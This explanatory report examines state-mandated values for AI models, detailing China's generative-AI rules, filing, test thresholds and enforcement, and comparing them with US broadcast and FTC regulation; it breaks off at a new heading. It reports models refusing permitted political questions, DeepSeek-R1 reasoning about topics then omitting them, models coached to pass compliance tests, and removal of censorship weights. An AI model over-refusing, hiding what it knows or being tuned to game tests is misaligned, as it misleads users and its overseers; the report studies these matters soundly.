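# State-mandated values for AI models, and what broadcast regulation teaches about them

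## What does it mean for a state to specify a model's values?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Companies such as OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China build chatbots on these models, and people now ask the chatbots questions they used to take to a newspaper or a search engine. Models differ consistently in how they answer. Asked about a government's record, one model may list its abuses, while another praises its achievements or declines to discuss the matter. Model values are these stable tendencies in what a model says, refuses and favours, whether or not the model believes anything.

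A value mandate is a legal rule, contract term or form of official pressure that specifies what a developer's model may, must or must not say or favour. China was among the first countries to write such rules for generative AI. The United States has instead approached the subject through government purchasing and consumer law. A mandate can achieve different things depending on which stage of a chatbot's development it applies to.

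### Where a model's values come from

Developers shape a model's values through its training data, post-training, system instructions, and filters on inputs and outputs. All four can affect a chatbot's answer to a single question, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in Beijing in June 1989. The Chinese army crushed the protests centred on the square that month, and the number of people it killed remains in dispute.

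The answer depends first on the text the model was trained on. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, its millions or billions of internal numbers, until it predicts a very large body of text well. If engineers have removed every page about the shootings, the model has little to draw on. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, note that a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining unless somebody supplies it later, and cite press reports that Chinese companies filter out "problematic" text at this stage.

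State-scripted text in the training data can also tilt a model's answers, even if nothing is deleted. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of a widely available training dataset for documents with passages matching articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They then gave a small open model extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was and the retrained one denied it. The researchers acknowledge that giving a small model extra training only roughly imitates changing a large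 model's training data, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

A pretrained model continues text, often aimlessly, and post-training turns it into a useful assistant. The developer shows it examples of good answers, has people (or another model working from written principles) rate competing answers, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. If the raters reward a polite refusal whenever Tiananmen comes up, the model will learn to refuse. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, as a product of post-training under state constraints. It responded to political questions with refusals or the party line. Outside groups later removed the weights most closely associated with censorship and reported that the model then answered such questions while keeping most of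 its other abilities, which suggests that the refusals had hidden knowledge the model still had.

The next method is to use system instructions, which are lines of text, usually hidden from the user, that the company places before every conversation. An instruction to take no position on the events of 1989 would change the assistant's answer at once, without retraining. This method is easy but crude. Ball and Hackemann attribute shifts towards Elon Musk's opinions in Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to edits of this kind. Some of the same edits, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to give antisemitic replies and praise Hitler.

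Finally, separate programs may inspect the question before the model receives it and the answer before the user does. DeepSeek's app can cut off or overwrite a reply that has already begun to appear. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics through the company's API, and some requests returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk".

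A user who gets no account of Tiananmen cannot easily tell which of these mechanisms is responsible, and Lin observes that outside researchers often cannot tell either when the model is closed. The mechanism strongly affects how far a mandate reaches. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restriction in the software around a model binds only that company's service, whereas a restriction in the weights is in every copy, including copies that people run in other countries.

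Some developers publish a model specification, a document stating how their model should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions from highest to lowest authority: fixed "root" rules, OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from businesses that build on the model, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes to a model's behaviour because of local laws. It also says that adapting its consumer products to a place should never override the document's weightier principles, except to comply with the law. A legally binding value mandate can therefore displace the published specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the specification describes the model and leaves out other parts of the product, such as monitoring and policy enforcement.

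### Why there is no untouched version

There is no neutral model underneath all this for a bad government to spoil or a good one to restore. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy against developers who suppress "accuracy" in favour of other aims. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that want the proposal withdrawn, replied that developers have no unaltered baseline to return to. The pretrained model reflects whatever text its makers happened to collect, and turning it into a usable assistant requires deciding which answers are better. Lin, who has no stake in that dispute, reaches the same conclusion. Post-training writes new behaviour into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge rather than adding a separate layer, and the pretraining text already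 carries the norms and omissions of the people who wrote it.

The Tiananmen question shows the difficulty. A writer must choose whether to call the event a massacre, a crackdown or an incident, whether to give one estimate of the dead or several, and whether to include the government's reasons. Declining to answer does not avoid the problem. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger, and that a position midway between two camps is still a position.

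Models can still differ in how slanted they are, and Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree. State direction is also not necessarily just another bias. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, distinguish between biases that a model absorbs from society and restrictions that a government compels a company to apply. The distinction is sound, though often hard for outsiders to draw. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that a developer's home region affects the choice of training text, the languages the model supports and the moderation of its output, partly because of local law, and that these influences are difficult to separate.

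State media may shift a model's answers without being a value mandate. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces state outlets from 136 countries in training data. A government that fills the web with its own articles gives no order to any developer, yet it may influence even models it has no power to regulate. A value mandate is narrower, in that it replaces certain choices of the developer with choices of the state.

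### The levers

A government can make that replacement in several ways. It can require approval before release, as China's Interim Measures of 2023 do for services offered to the public that can influence opinion. It can ban particular outputs and punish companies whose models produce them. It can block services that do not comply. Western chatbots are not available in China, and in 2023 the authorities also blocked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. A government can also build its own models or supply training data to other developers. The *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, has prepared a "mainstream values corpus" as safe training text for them, according to Ball and Hackemann.

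A government may also attach conditions to the models it buys. A US executive order of July 2025 does this for federal agencies through two Unbiased AI Principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The three groups accept that this may well be lawful for models the government procures, but they object to the government extending its disapproval of certain ideas to the private market. Consumer-protection law could do that. Under the FTC's theory, as reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026), a company whose chatbot gives answers reflecting "ideological objectives" may be breaking the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

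The last lever, jawboning, needs no rule. It is informal official pressure on a private speaker, backed by the threat of regulatory action. Samples and Matzko (2020) recount in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* that in 1970 Charles Colson, an aide to President Nixon, met privately with the heads of the television networks about their coverage and found them "accommodating, cordial and almost apologetic". Vague rules make this pressure easier, since a company that cannot tell what a rule requires has to ask or guess what the official wants.

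Companies also guess cautiously about what is forbidden. A chilling effect occurs when speakers withhold lawful speech because they fear punishment or the cost of defending it. Liu and colleagues explain that AI developers are prone to this because refusing broadly is safer when a firm faces penalties for letting forbidden content through and none for refusing too much. The loss is also hard to detect because only the person who asked the question sees a chatbot's refusal, whereas researchers can find and count deleted posts on a social network.

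### What a mandate can demand

Whatever the lever, the demand behind it takes one of four forms, which raise different problems.

A mandate to exclude forbids certain content, such as descriptions of the shootings at Tiananmen, and an official can check compliance with a list of questions. A mandate to include requires content, and its effect depends largely on how specific it is. The Interim Measures call for output that upholds "core socialist values", which affects what an answer concludes. The fairness doctrine, a US broadcasting policy in force from 1949 to 1987, was looser. *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions* (Magarian, 2012) summarizes its first duty as spending a reasonable share of airtime on issues of public importance. A station could meet that duty without taking any particular view.

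The doctrine's other duty, to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard, is the standard example of a mandate to be balanced. Under such a rule, somebody has to decide which views count, such as whether an answer about 1989 must include the claim that the army behaved with restraint. Fisher and colleagues note that any definition of the "reasonable" views will be contentious, and that presenting a weak claim beside a strong one can mislead people about the merits of both.

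A disclosure mandate requires the developer to reveal something about a model's answers without having to change them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, makes developers report training methods and data to the authorities. Disclosure is usually the lightest demand, but it can start to work like a rule about content. As the three groups read the FTC's proposal, a developer that puts other aims above accuracy would have to change its model or attach a prominent, lasting disclaimer, and the agency would judge whether the disclaimer was adequate.

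### Spectrum, licences and the comparison with broadcasting

Radio and television stations broadcast on particular frequencies, and the usable range of frequencies is called the spectrum. If two stations in the same area use the same frequency, they interfere with each other, and listeners may hear neither. To prevent this, the US Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission to assign frequencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced it in 1934.

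A broadcaster holds a licence to use its frequency for a fixed term and must then apply for renewal, when critics and rivals can object. Congress told the regulator to act in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" but did not define the phrase, and the same Act forbade censorship. Samples and Matzko, who oppose extending this standard to the internet, doubt that anyone could obey both instructions, since a regulator can hardly prefer one station's programmes to another's without judging speech. Much money depended on the regulator's decisions, because applicants had to raise the capital for a station before they applied for a frequency. The well-connected lobbied commissioners and congressmen for favourable treatment. This is one form of capture, which means turning a rule to the benefit of the regulated industry, the party in power or an organised group.

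American courts allowed such supervision of broadcasters but would not have allowed it for newspapers. They relied on the scarcity rationale, the argument that government may regulate content on the air because there are too few frequencies for everyone. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court Should Overturn the Fairness Doctrine* (2025) calls this reasoning obsolete, but the Supreme Court has not overruled it. The FCC's authority over content is still roughly limited to what is broadcast over the airwaves. Revolutions in Communication's *Fairness Doctrine & the Equal Time Rule* relates that in February 2026, CBS lawyers told the talk-show host Stephen Colbert that he could not broadcast an interview with the politician James Talarico, so he put it on YouTube.

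Within those limits, the FCC rarely needs to revoke a licence, its heaviest sanction. By law it may do so only for wilful or repeated violations, and *Response to Brendan Carr 3.26* (2026), a reply to the FCC's chairman, cites a count of eight findings of news distortion between 1969 and 2019. But the FCC also has power over media mergers, and in March 2026 Carr threatened broadcasters with the loss of their licences if they did not "correct course" on the news, according to Bloomberg Law's *How Trump's FCC Is Policing Speech on TV Networks* (2026).

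State regulation of AI models resembles broadcast regulation in several ways, although models use no scarce frequencies, so the original legal reason for regulating broadcasters does not carry over by itself. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, make the leading models, and their audience is large and growing. In a survey of six countries that Ball and Hackemann cite, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. Standards such as "core socialist values" and "ideological neutrality" are about as vague as the "public interest" ever was, and the officials who apply them control approvals and contracts that the companies need. A broadcaster with a merger awaiting approval has reason to listen when the FCC's chairman complains about the news, and a developer waiting for permission to release a model, or bidding for a federal contract,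 is in much the same position.

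## What do China's rules require, and how are they enforced?

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator of online content. In practice, filing is more like applying for a permit than notifying the authorities, because the company has to show that its model avoids a long list of forbidden content. The duty comes from the Interim Measures, which the CAC and six other state bodies issued in July 2023. A national standard in force since November 2025 describes the test in detail, including the number of questions and the pass mark.

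### The Interim Measures

Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the English translation reproduced by AGORA, requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party adopted these twelve terms in 2012. They include patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, and nobody could mark a chatbot's answer against them directly. The same clause also lists prohibited content, which is easier to test for: incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to national security or "the nation's image", separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Most countries prohibit some of this, but harm to the nation's image is an unusual offence because an accurate answer can cause it.

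The rest of Article 4 would look familiar to a European or American regulator. Providers must guard against discrimination when they design algorithms and choose training data, respect intellectual property and other people's rights, and make their output more accurate and reliable. The measures do not rank Article 4's duties. A truthful answer about the Tiananmen shootings would be accurate but would damage the nation's image, and the developer has to decide which duty prevails. Article 9 holds the provider responsible, as the producer, for whatever its service generates, so a cautious company is unlikely to choose accuracy.

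The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services provided through an API. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. These measures therefore do not stop a bank from running an unfiltered model for its own staff, or a developer from selling a different version abroad. They do not mention developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to notify other agencies, which take "technical measures" against it, and this is the legal basis for blocking such services.

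Providers also have duties after launch. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. If users use the service for illegal purposes, the provider must warn them or cut them off, keep records and report that too. The rules on what a model may generate therefore also require providers to monitor their users.

Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms only if their services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not define this phrase, but a general-purpose chatbot almost certainly fits it. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have made every provider apply for an assessment before serving the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The CAC revised the draft substantially after public comments, and the law firm Han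 Kun (2023) found the final text more tolerant of immature services and more encouraging to innovation.

The penalties look modest as written. Under Article 21, regulators apply existing statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Where those statutes don't cover a violation, regulators may warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault, and they may suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. A suspension could well hurt a company more than a fine if it is racing its rivals to release new models.

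### Filing and registration

"Filing" can refer to more than one procedure, which the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau distinguishes in its guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Algorithm filing comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, and a company submits it online within ten working days of starting its service. Large-model filing is more demanding. A company applies to the provincial office of the CAC, which forwards the application to the national CAC, and the national CAC publishes the names and filing numbers of the services that succeed. A company whose product merely calls a model that somebody else has filed needs only to register with the local office.

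By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* recorded totals of 302 and 105 at the end of 2024. In 22 months, filed services roughly quadrupled and registered applications grew ninefold. Every product must display its model's name and its filing or registration number, so an inspector can spot a product that has neither number. The notice gives no figure for rejected or abandoned applications, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

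Local officials seem to want companies to succeed. Beijing's city government announced in February 2026 that 216 models had completed filing there, more than in any other Chinese city. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported that the city had introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants and cut the average filing time to two months. Foreign companies can also file. According to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple completed filing in November 2026 to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops.

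### A standard that turns values into numbers

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, provides a way to measure compliance, which Article 4 lacks. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but an applicant can hardly ignore it because, according to its introduction, it is meant to support filing, registration, testing and evaluation. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the text to a technical document that the same standards committee published in February 2024.

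An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates core socialist values, and they repeat the prohibitions of Article 4 almost word for word. Nine concern discrimination. Five cover commercial wrongs, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets, and seven cover harms to other people, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The remaining two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information.

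The developer's work begins with the training data. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer repeats the check and must leave out any source that exceeds 5%. Because the limit applies to the whole source, it can remove far more than the offending pages. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's pages criticised the Chinese government, and the checkers judged all of them harmful to the national image, the developer would have to leave out the whole newspaper, including its sport and science pages.

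Developers then filter all the remaining data using keywords, classifiers (models that sort text into categories), or human spot checks. Developers who use foreign data, which here includes material from Hong Kong and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard sets no ratio.

In post-training, the people who label examples must receive instruction in the relevant law and pass an assessment before they start. A reviewer must approve every label intended to make the model safer, but labels that teach it ordinary tasks need only spot checks. Developers must also treat the safety of the output as one of the main measures of its quality during training.

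The company prepares a keyword library and several banks of questions for the assessment. The library needs at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and the company must update it every week. These category minimums add up to only 2,500 keywords, so companies choose most of the list themselves. One bank has at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and the company updates it every month.

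Two further banks, each of at least 500 questions, test what the model declines to discuss. One contains questions that the model must refuse, spread across the core-values and discrimination risks. The other contains questions that it must answer even though they are close to forbidden topics. These must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model cannot avoid Chinese politics altogether. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reported in 2024 that the CAC had capped refusals to stop chatbots from evading every political topic. The model's answers must also avoid the listed risks, so the two requirements together push it towards an acceptable account of Chinese politics.

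### Working the pass mark

The standard gives a minimum sample and a threshold for each check, from which the permitted number of failures follows.

| Check | Minimum sample | Threshold | Result needed on the minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | At most 160 bad items |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | At most 100 risky answers |
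| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | At least 285 refusals |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | At most 15 refusals |

Testers check the model's answers to the 1,000 questions both by hand and with software, and at least 90% must pass each check. Software also checks at least a tenth of the training data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

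A model that refused every question would do perfectly on the 1,000 test questions, because its refusals would contain no listed risk, and it would correctly refuse all 300 forbidden questions. It would fail only because it also refused the 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions are thus the only real check on excessive caution. They qualify Liu and colleagues' argument that developers face no penalty for refusing too much, since developers do face one at the time of the test. After launch, the incentive to refuse too much returns.

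The 90% threshold leaves more room on politics than it appears to. The main bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each of the eight core-values risks, or 400 in total. If a company included no more than that, about 200 of the 1,000 sampled questions would concern those risks. A model could get half of them wrong and still pass if all its other answers were acceptable. The forbidden questions remove much of this slack, because the model may miss only 15 out of 300.

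Chance also affects the results. The test reliably catches models well below the passing mark, but is less reliable for those just below it. Suppose the question banks are large and testers draw from them at random. A model that gives risky answers 12% of the time would pass on fewer than 3% of samples of 1,000 questions, but one that gives them 11% of the time would pass on about one sample in six. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions would pass the refusal part of the test about one time in ten.

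The 90% requirement applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. A company therefore has to change the model itself, most obviously through its training data and post-training, because filtering the output afterwards would not meet the requirement. As a result, the restrictions end up in any weights the company later publishes.

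The standard requires a main bank of at least 2,000 questions, from which testers need draw only 1,000, though press accounts often describe a 2,000-question exam. Companies may prepare far more. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that the CAC expected between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions from each company, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. That report predates the final standard, and the CAC may since have reduced its demands, or officials may expect applicants to exceed the published minimums.

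### Campaigns, inspections and penalties

The CAC uses its "Clear and Bright" campaigns to pursue products that the filing process misses because their makers never apply. These campaigns run for a few months at a time and also cover fraud, pornography and fake news. The 2025 campaign on AI began in late April. Its first phase had six targets, and National Law Review lists AI products without filing or registration first. By 20 June officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 items of content and shut down 3,700 accounts, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), which carried the CAC's figures.

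The 2026 campaign was much bigger. Unfiled models and weak filtering were again among its first targets. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that officials acted against more than 14,000 products, 6 million items and 26,000 accounts in the first phase. Officials also took down nine open datasets. The whole country had 2,200 filed and registered services at the end of October, which suggests that filing reaches only part of the market. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the 14,000 products include websites and small custom agents, and the CAC does not break that total down by offence.

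It is also hard to tell from these totals how strictly the CAC enforces the political rules. The typical cases it published from the second phase, reproduced in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), involved invented disasters, faked celebrities, violent videos, cartoons harmful to children, automated comment accounts and AI parodies of classic novels. The only chatbot cases concerned agents that produced pornography or other material unsuitable for minors. When operators refused to correct the fault, officials issued warnings or fines, removed the services from app stores or shut them down. None of the published cases concerned a chatbot that criticised the Communist Party. Filing may stop such answers before release, or the CAC may prefer not to publicise them.

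Local offices do most of the inspecting. In Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek, officials examined companies' filters and training data and had them repeat tests often. Guangdong used automated patrols, site visits and *yuetan*, meetings to which officials summon a company to tell it what to fix. *Yuetan* is a recognised enforcement tool in China, though in the United States it might count as jawboning. The system covers thousands of products at a time, whereas the FCC has mostly dealt with broadcasters one licence at a time.

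App stores also check for compliance, so a company that depends on phone users can lose its market without any official acting against it. Two lawyers, 解 and 赵 (2023), report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services in July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The operator told developers they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. Huawei's store now checks new generative AI products for a filing, according to Xinhua.

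In 2026 the CAC extended its rules to cover the characters that models play, as well as what they say. In April it and four other agencies announced measures on humanlike interactive services, which took effect on 15 July. According to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), providers must manage security from a service's launch to its closure and may not pass users' conversations to third parties. ByteDance and Alibaba responded by withdrawing the feature that let users create their own AI characters in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported that both companies were removing these characters before the deadline. Such characters are hard to vet because users write them, which may explain why the companies removed them all rather than check each one. One service offering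 humanlike interaction did complete filing in September or October.

A general AI law may follow. *人工智能月刊* (2026), from the law firm Merits & Tree, noted in July that the state planning commission had promised to speed up work on one.

### How companies comply

Companies supplement training with other controls. One person quoted by Asia Business Daily described software that replaces a chatbot's answers in real time. During the 2026 campaign, Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and Zhipu, another developer, built a separate model to review conversations in which a user's purpose changes over several turns. DeepSeek added checks for malicious samples when it collects and prepares data. These measures suit users who lead a model towards a forbidden subject step by step, a threat that the 1,000 test questions represent poorly. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing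 the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, place such controls in a longer history that runs from the national firewall to the filters inside messaging services such as WeChat.

The standard also requires controls on users. A service must detect illegal or unhealthy questions, announce a limit on them, and take measures against users who exceed it, such as suspending them. A model that runs on a phone needs its own regularly updated keyword library and a log that the phone can upload when it is next online. Without this rule, people could escape much of the system by running a model offline.

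Specialised agencies now help companies pass the test in the filing procedure. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a Wall Street Journal report that compared these agencies, which train a client's chatbot to give the expected responses, to test-preparation services. Such businesses already existed before the final standard. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a 2024 Financial Times passage on the CAC's limits on refusals, which cited staff at groups that guide companies through the process. Other consultants sell help to foreign companies. Sabio, in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, warns potential clients that filing can affect a product's architecture, its hosting and the choice of Chinese partner.

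Companies can coach their models for the test, since they assemble the question banks themselves and the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model before testing it again. A pass may then show that the model has learned to handle the kinds of questions its makers expected, but little about how it handles others. That may be enough for the CAC if it mainly wants companies to take responsibility. Independent measurements of refusal rates are a better guide to how the models treat ordinary users.

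Judging by the campaigns' targets, some companies launch without filing. A small developer may not know that its product counts as able to influence opinion, or may hope to earn some money before anyone notices. Registration exists partly for such companies, and its rapid growth suggests that many would rather build on a filed model than take their own through the full procedure.

### Who wrote the test?

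The preface to the standard lists 41 drafting organisations. Of these, 23 are companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax and 01.AI. Eight are universities, and most of the rest are state institutes and laboratories, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Many of the companies must now pass a test they helped to write, which in a Western democracy would prompt suspicions of regulatory capture.

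Some evidence supports that reading. A company that has to update 10,000 keywords weekly and thousands of questions monthly needs permanent staff, which Alibaba can afford far more easily than a start-up can. Start-ups that cannot afford the staff may register instead, which means building their products on a filed model, and several of the drafters sell access to theirs. The drafters also gained an assessment in which companies assemble their own questions.

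The political content is harder to explain by industry influence. The eight core-values risks come from Article 4, which government bodies had issued almost two years before the standard appeared, and the companies had no evident power to soften them. CSET's translators note that the final version goes into much more detail than an earlier draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. Companies that controlled the drafting would be unlikely to have added to their own burdens in this way.

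The need for technical expertise is a simpler explanation for much of the text. The standard is workable largely because people who build models helped write it. Officials could decide that a model must not harm the national image, but they needed engineers to tell them how to sample a dataset, look for hidden backdoors in a model or test whether it refuses too little or too much.

The state may also have co-opted the companies by involving them in the drafting. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that Beijing worked on the rules with AI companies. A company named in the preface would find it hard to complain later that the rules are unreasonable, though it may have had little choice about taking part. No public record shows who proposed which clause, so the case for co-option rests more on the companies' position as drafters than on anything they are known to have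 done. Most likely, the state set the aims and the companies supplied the methods, and the larger companies came away with rules that suit them better than they suit smaller rivals.

### Beijing's reasons and the limits of enforcement

The stated aims of the Interim Measures are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Article 3 places "equal emphasis on development and security". Xi Jinping has spoken of AI's "unprecedented risks", and Woo reports that the government has added AI to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. One of Xi's lieutenants compared AI without safety to driving on a motorway without brakes. Many people would agree with much of this, and any government might want to reduce several of the 31 risks, such as leaks of personal data. Woo gives a more political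 explanation, which is that Beijing fears chatbots will prompt people to question the Party's rule. This fear does not appear explicitly in the official statements, but the standard's keyword requirements support Woo's explanation. Each core-values risk needs twice as many keywords as each kind of discrimination, and the keyword library need not cover privacy or copyright at all.

The same government wants Chinese models to compete with American ones. People familiar with its thinking told Woo that officials were wary that too much regulation would leave China in second place. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a cycle in which the leadership left AI companies largely alone between 2017 and early 2020, when it wanted growth, and then reasserted control until late 2022. Confidence in Chinese technology and the strength of the economy had usually risen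 and fallen together, but after DeepSeek's success confidence recovered while the economy stayed weak. Carnegie thinks this makes the next policy shift hard to predict. The CAC could tighten or relax enforcement considerably without changing its rules, by changing how many questions it asks and which companies it visits.

CSET's translators doubt that the CAC can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese developers. Filing takes about two months even in Beijing, and a developer may update its model several times in that time. The standard leaves it to the company to repeat the assessment after an important update. Many of the other checks consist of reading the company's own documents, such as sampling records, training logs and staff assessments, which a careless company could fill in afterwards.

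The doubts apply much more to the rules on training data than to those on chatbots' answers. Officials, rival companies and members of the public can all confirm that a chatbot refuses to discuss Tiananmen by asking it. Officials would need access to the data and a lot of time to establish whether 4% or 6% of a website's text was "unhealthy" when a developer collected it. Companies therefore have good reason to concentrate on the answers, which inspectors can easily check.

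## Do models follow their government's line?

Chinese models mostly follow their government's line on subjects that Chinese censors care about, either by refusing to answer or giving the official version. But they answer everyday moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. Governments also seem to influence models made in countries they don't govern.

Researchers usually study whether models follow their government's line by asking many models the same questions and sorting the answers. This method shows fairly reliably how a model behaves, but it is much harder to tell whether a law caused that behavior.

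### Refusals and false answers

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* compared four Chinese models with five American ones, all from 2023 or early 2025. Pan and Xu drew 145 questions about Chinese politics from three sources: events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked each model all 145 questions in 100 separate conversations, shuffling the order each time, although Baidu's Ernie Bot completed fewer.

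When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even without counting the refusals.

The results on accuracy were less clear. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that the researchers could score, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than those. In one wrong answer, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Models also give false answers on subjects that their training data barely covers, so a false answer is weaker evidence of censorship than a refusal.

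Some refusals had little to do with politics. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

### Is the law the cause?

Chinese models might differ for other reasons. They learn from more Chinese text, which decades of censorship have left with gaps. Their makers may have had less money and computing power, or customers who wanted different things. Pan and Xu tested these explanations in two ways.

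If Chinese training text were the main cause of refusals, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

They then looked separately at 30 of the 145 questions, on less sensitive topics such as regulations and historical events that the government allows people to discuss. They confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine had information on these topics. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often than the more sensitive ones, and the gap with the American models shrank. A model that was simply less capable, or built for a different market, should have done badly on both sets.

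These tests are strong evidence against the explanations based on money and markets, but weaker evidence against the one based on training text. Censors delete text on the sensitive topics, so gaps in the training data could produce the same pattern. The language comparison is also less decisive than it looks, because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another. When Waight and colleagues gave a small model extra training on Chinese state media, its answers in other languages also became more favourable to the Chinese government, especially in languages with similar writing systems.

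DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the two can be compared. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* did this for 646 sensitive topics. Only 12 (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. On another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning contained key words from the topic but the answer contained none. This never happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the assassination of Shinzo Abe. If R1 could reason about a subject and then avoid it, ignorance probably doesn't explain the omission. But counting key words is a crude test, since a model can repeat a question's words without knowing anything about the subject, and an answer can discuss the subject in other words.

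The 1.9% also seems surprisingly low compared with the 36% that Pan and Xu recorded for DeepSeek. Much of the difference is probably because Pan and Xu counted short apologies as refusals, whereas the audit's figure covers only errors and blanks. The audit also asked the model to "comment on this social issue", which is easier to answer vaguely than a factual question.

The timing of the rules is a final hint that regulation causes the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. But it also came out of a university, and a single early model is too little evidence to show that the rules made the difference. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved causation, because they observed only finished models and no company has built the same model both with and without the rules. Regulation still seems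 the most likely main cause, because the law explicitly requires this behaviour.

### What newer models refuse

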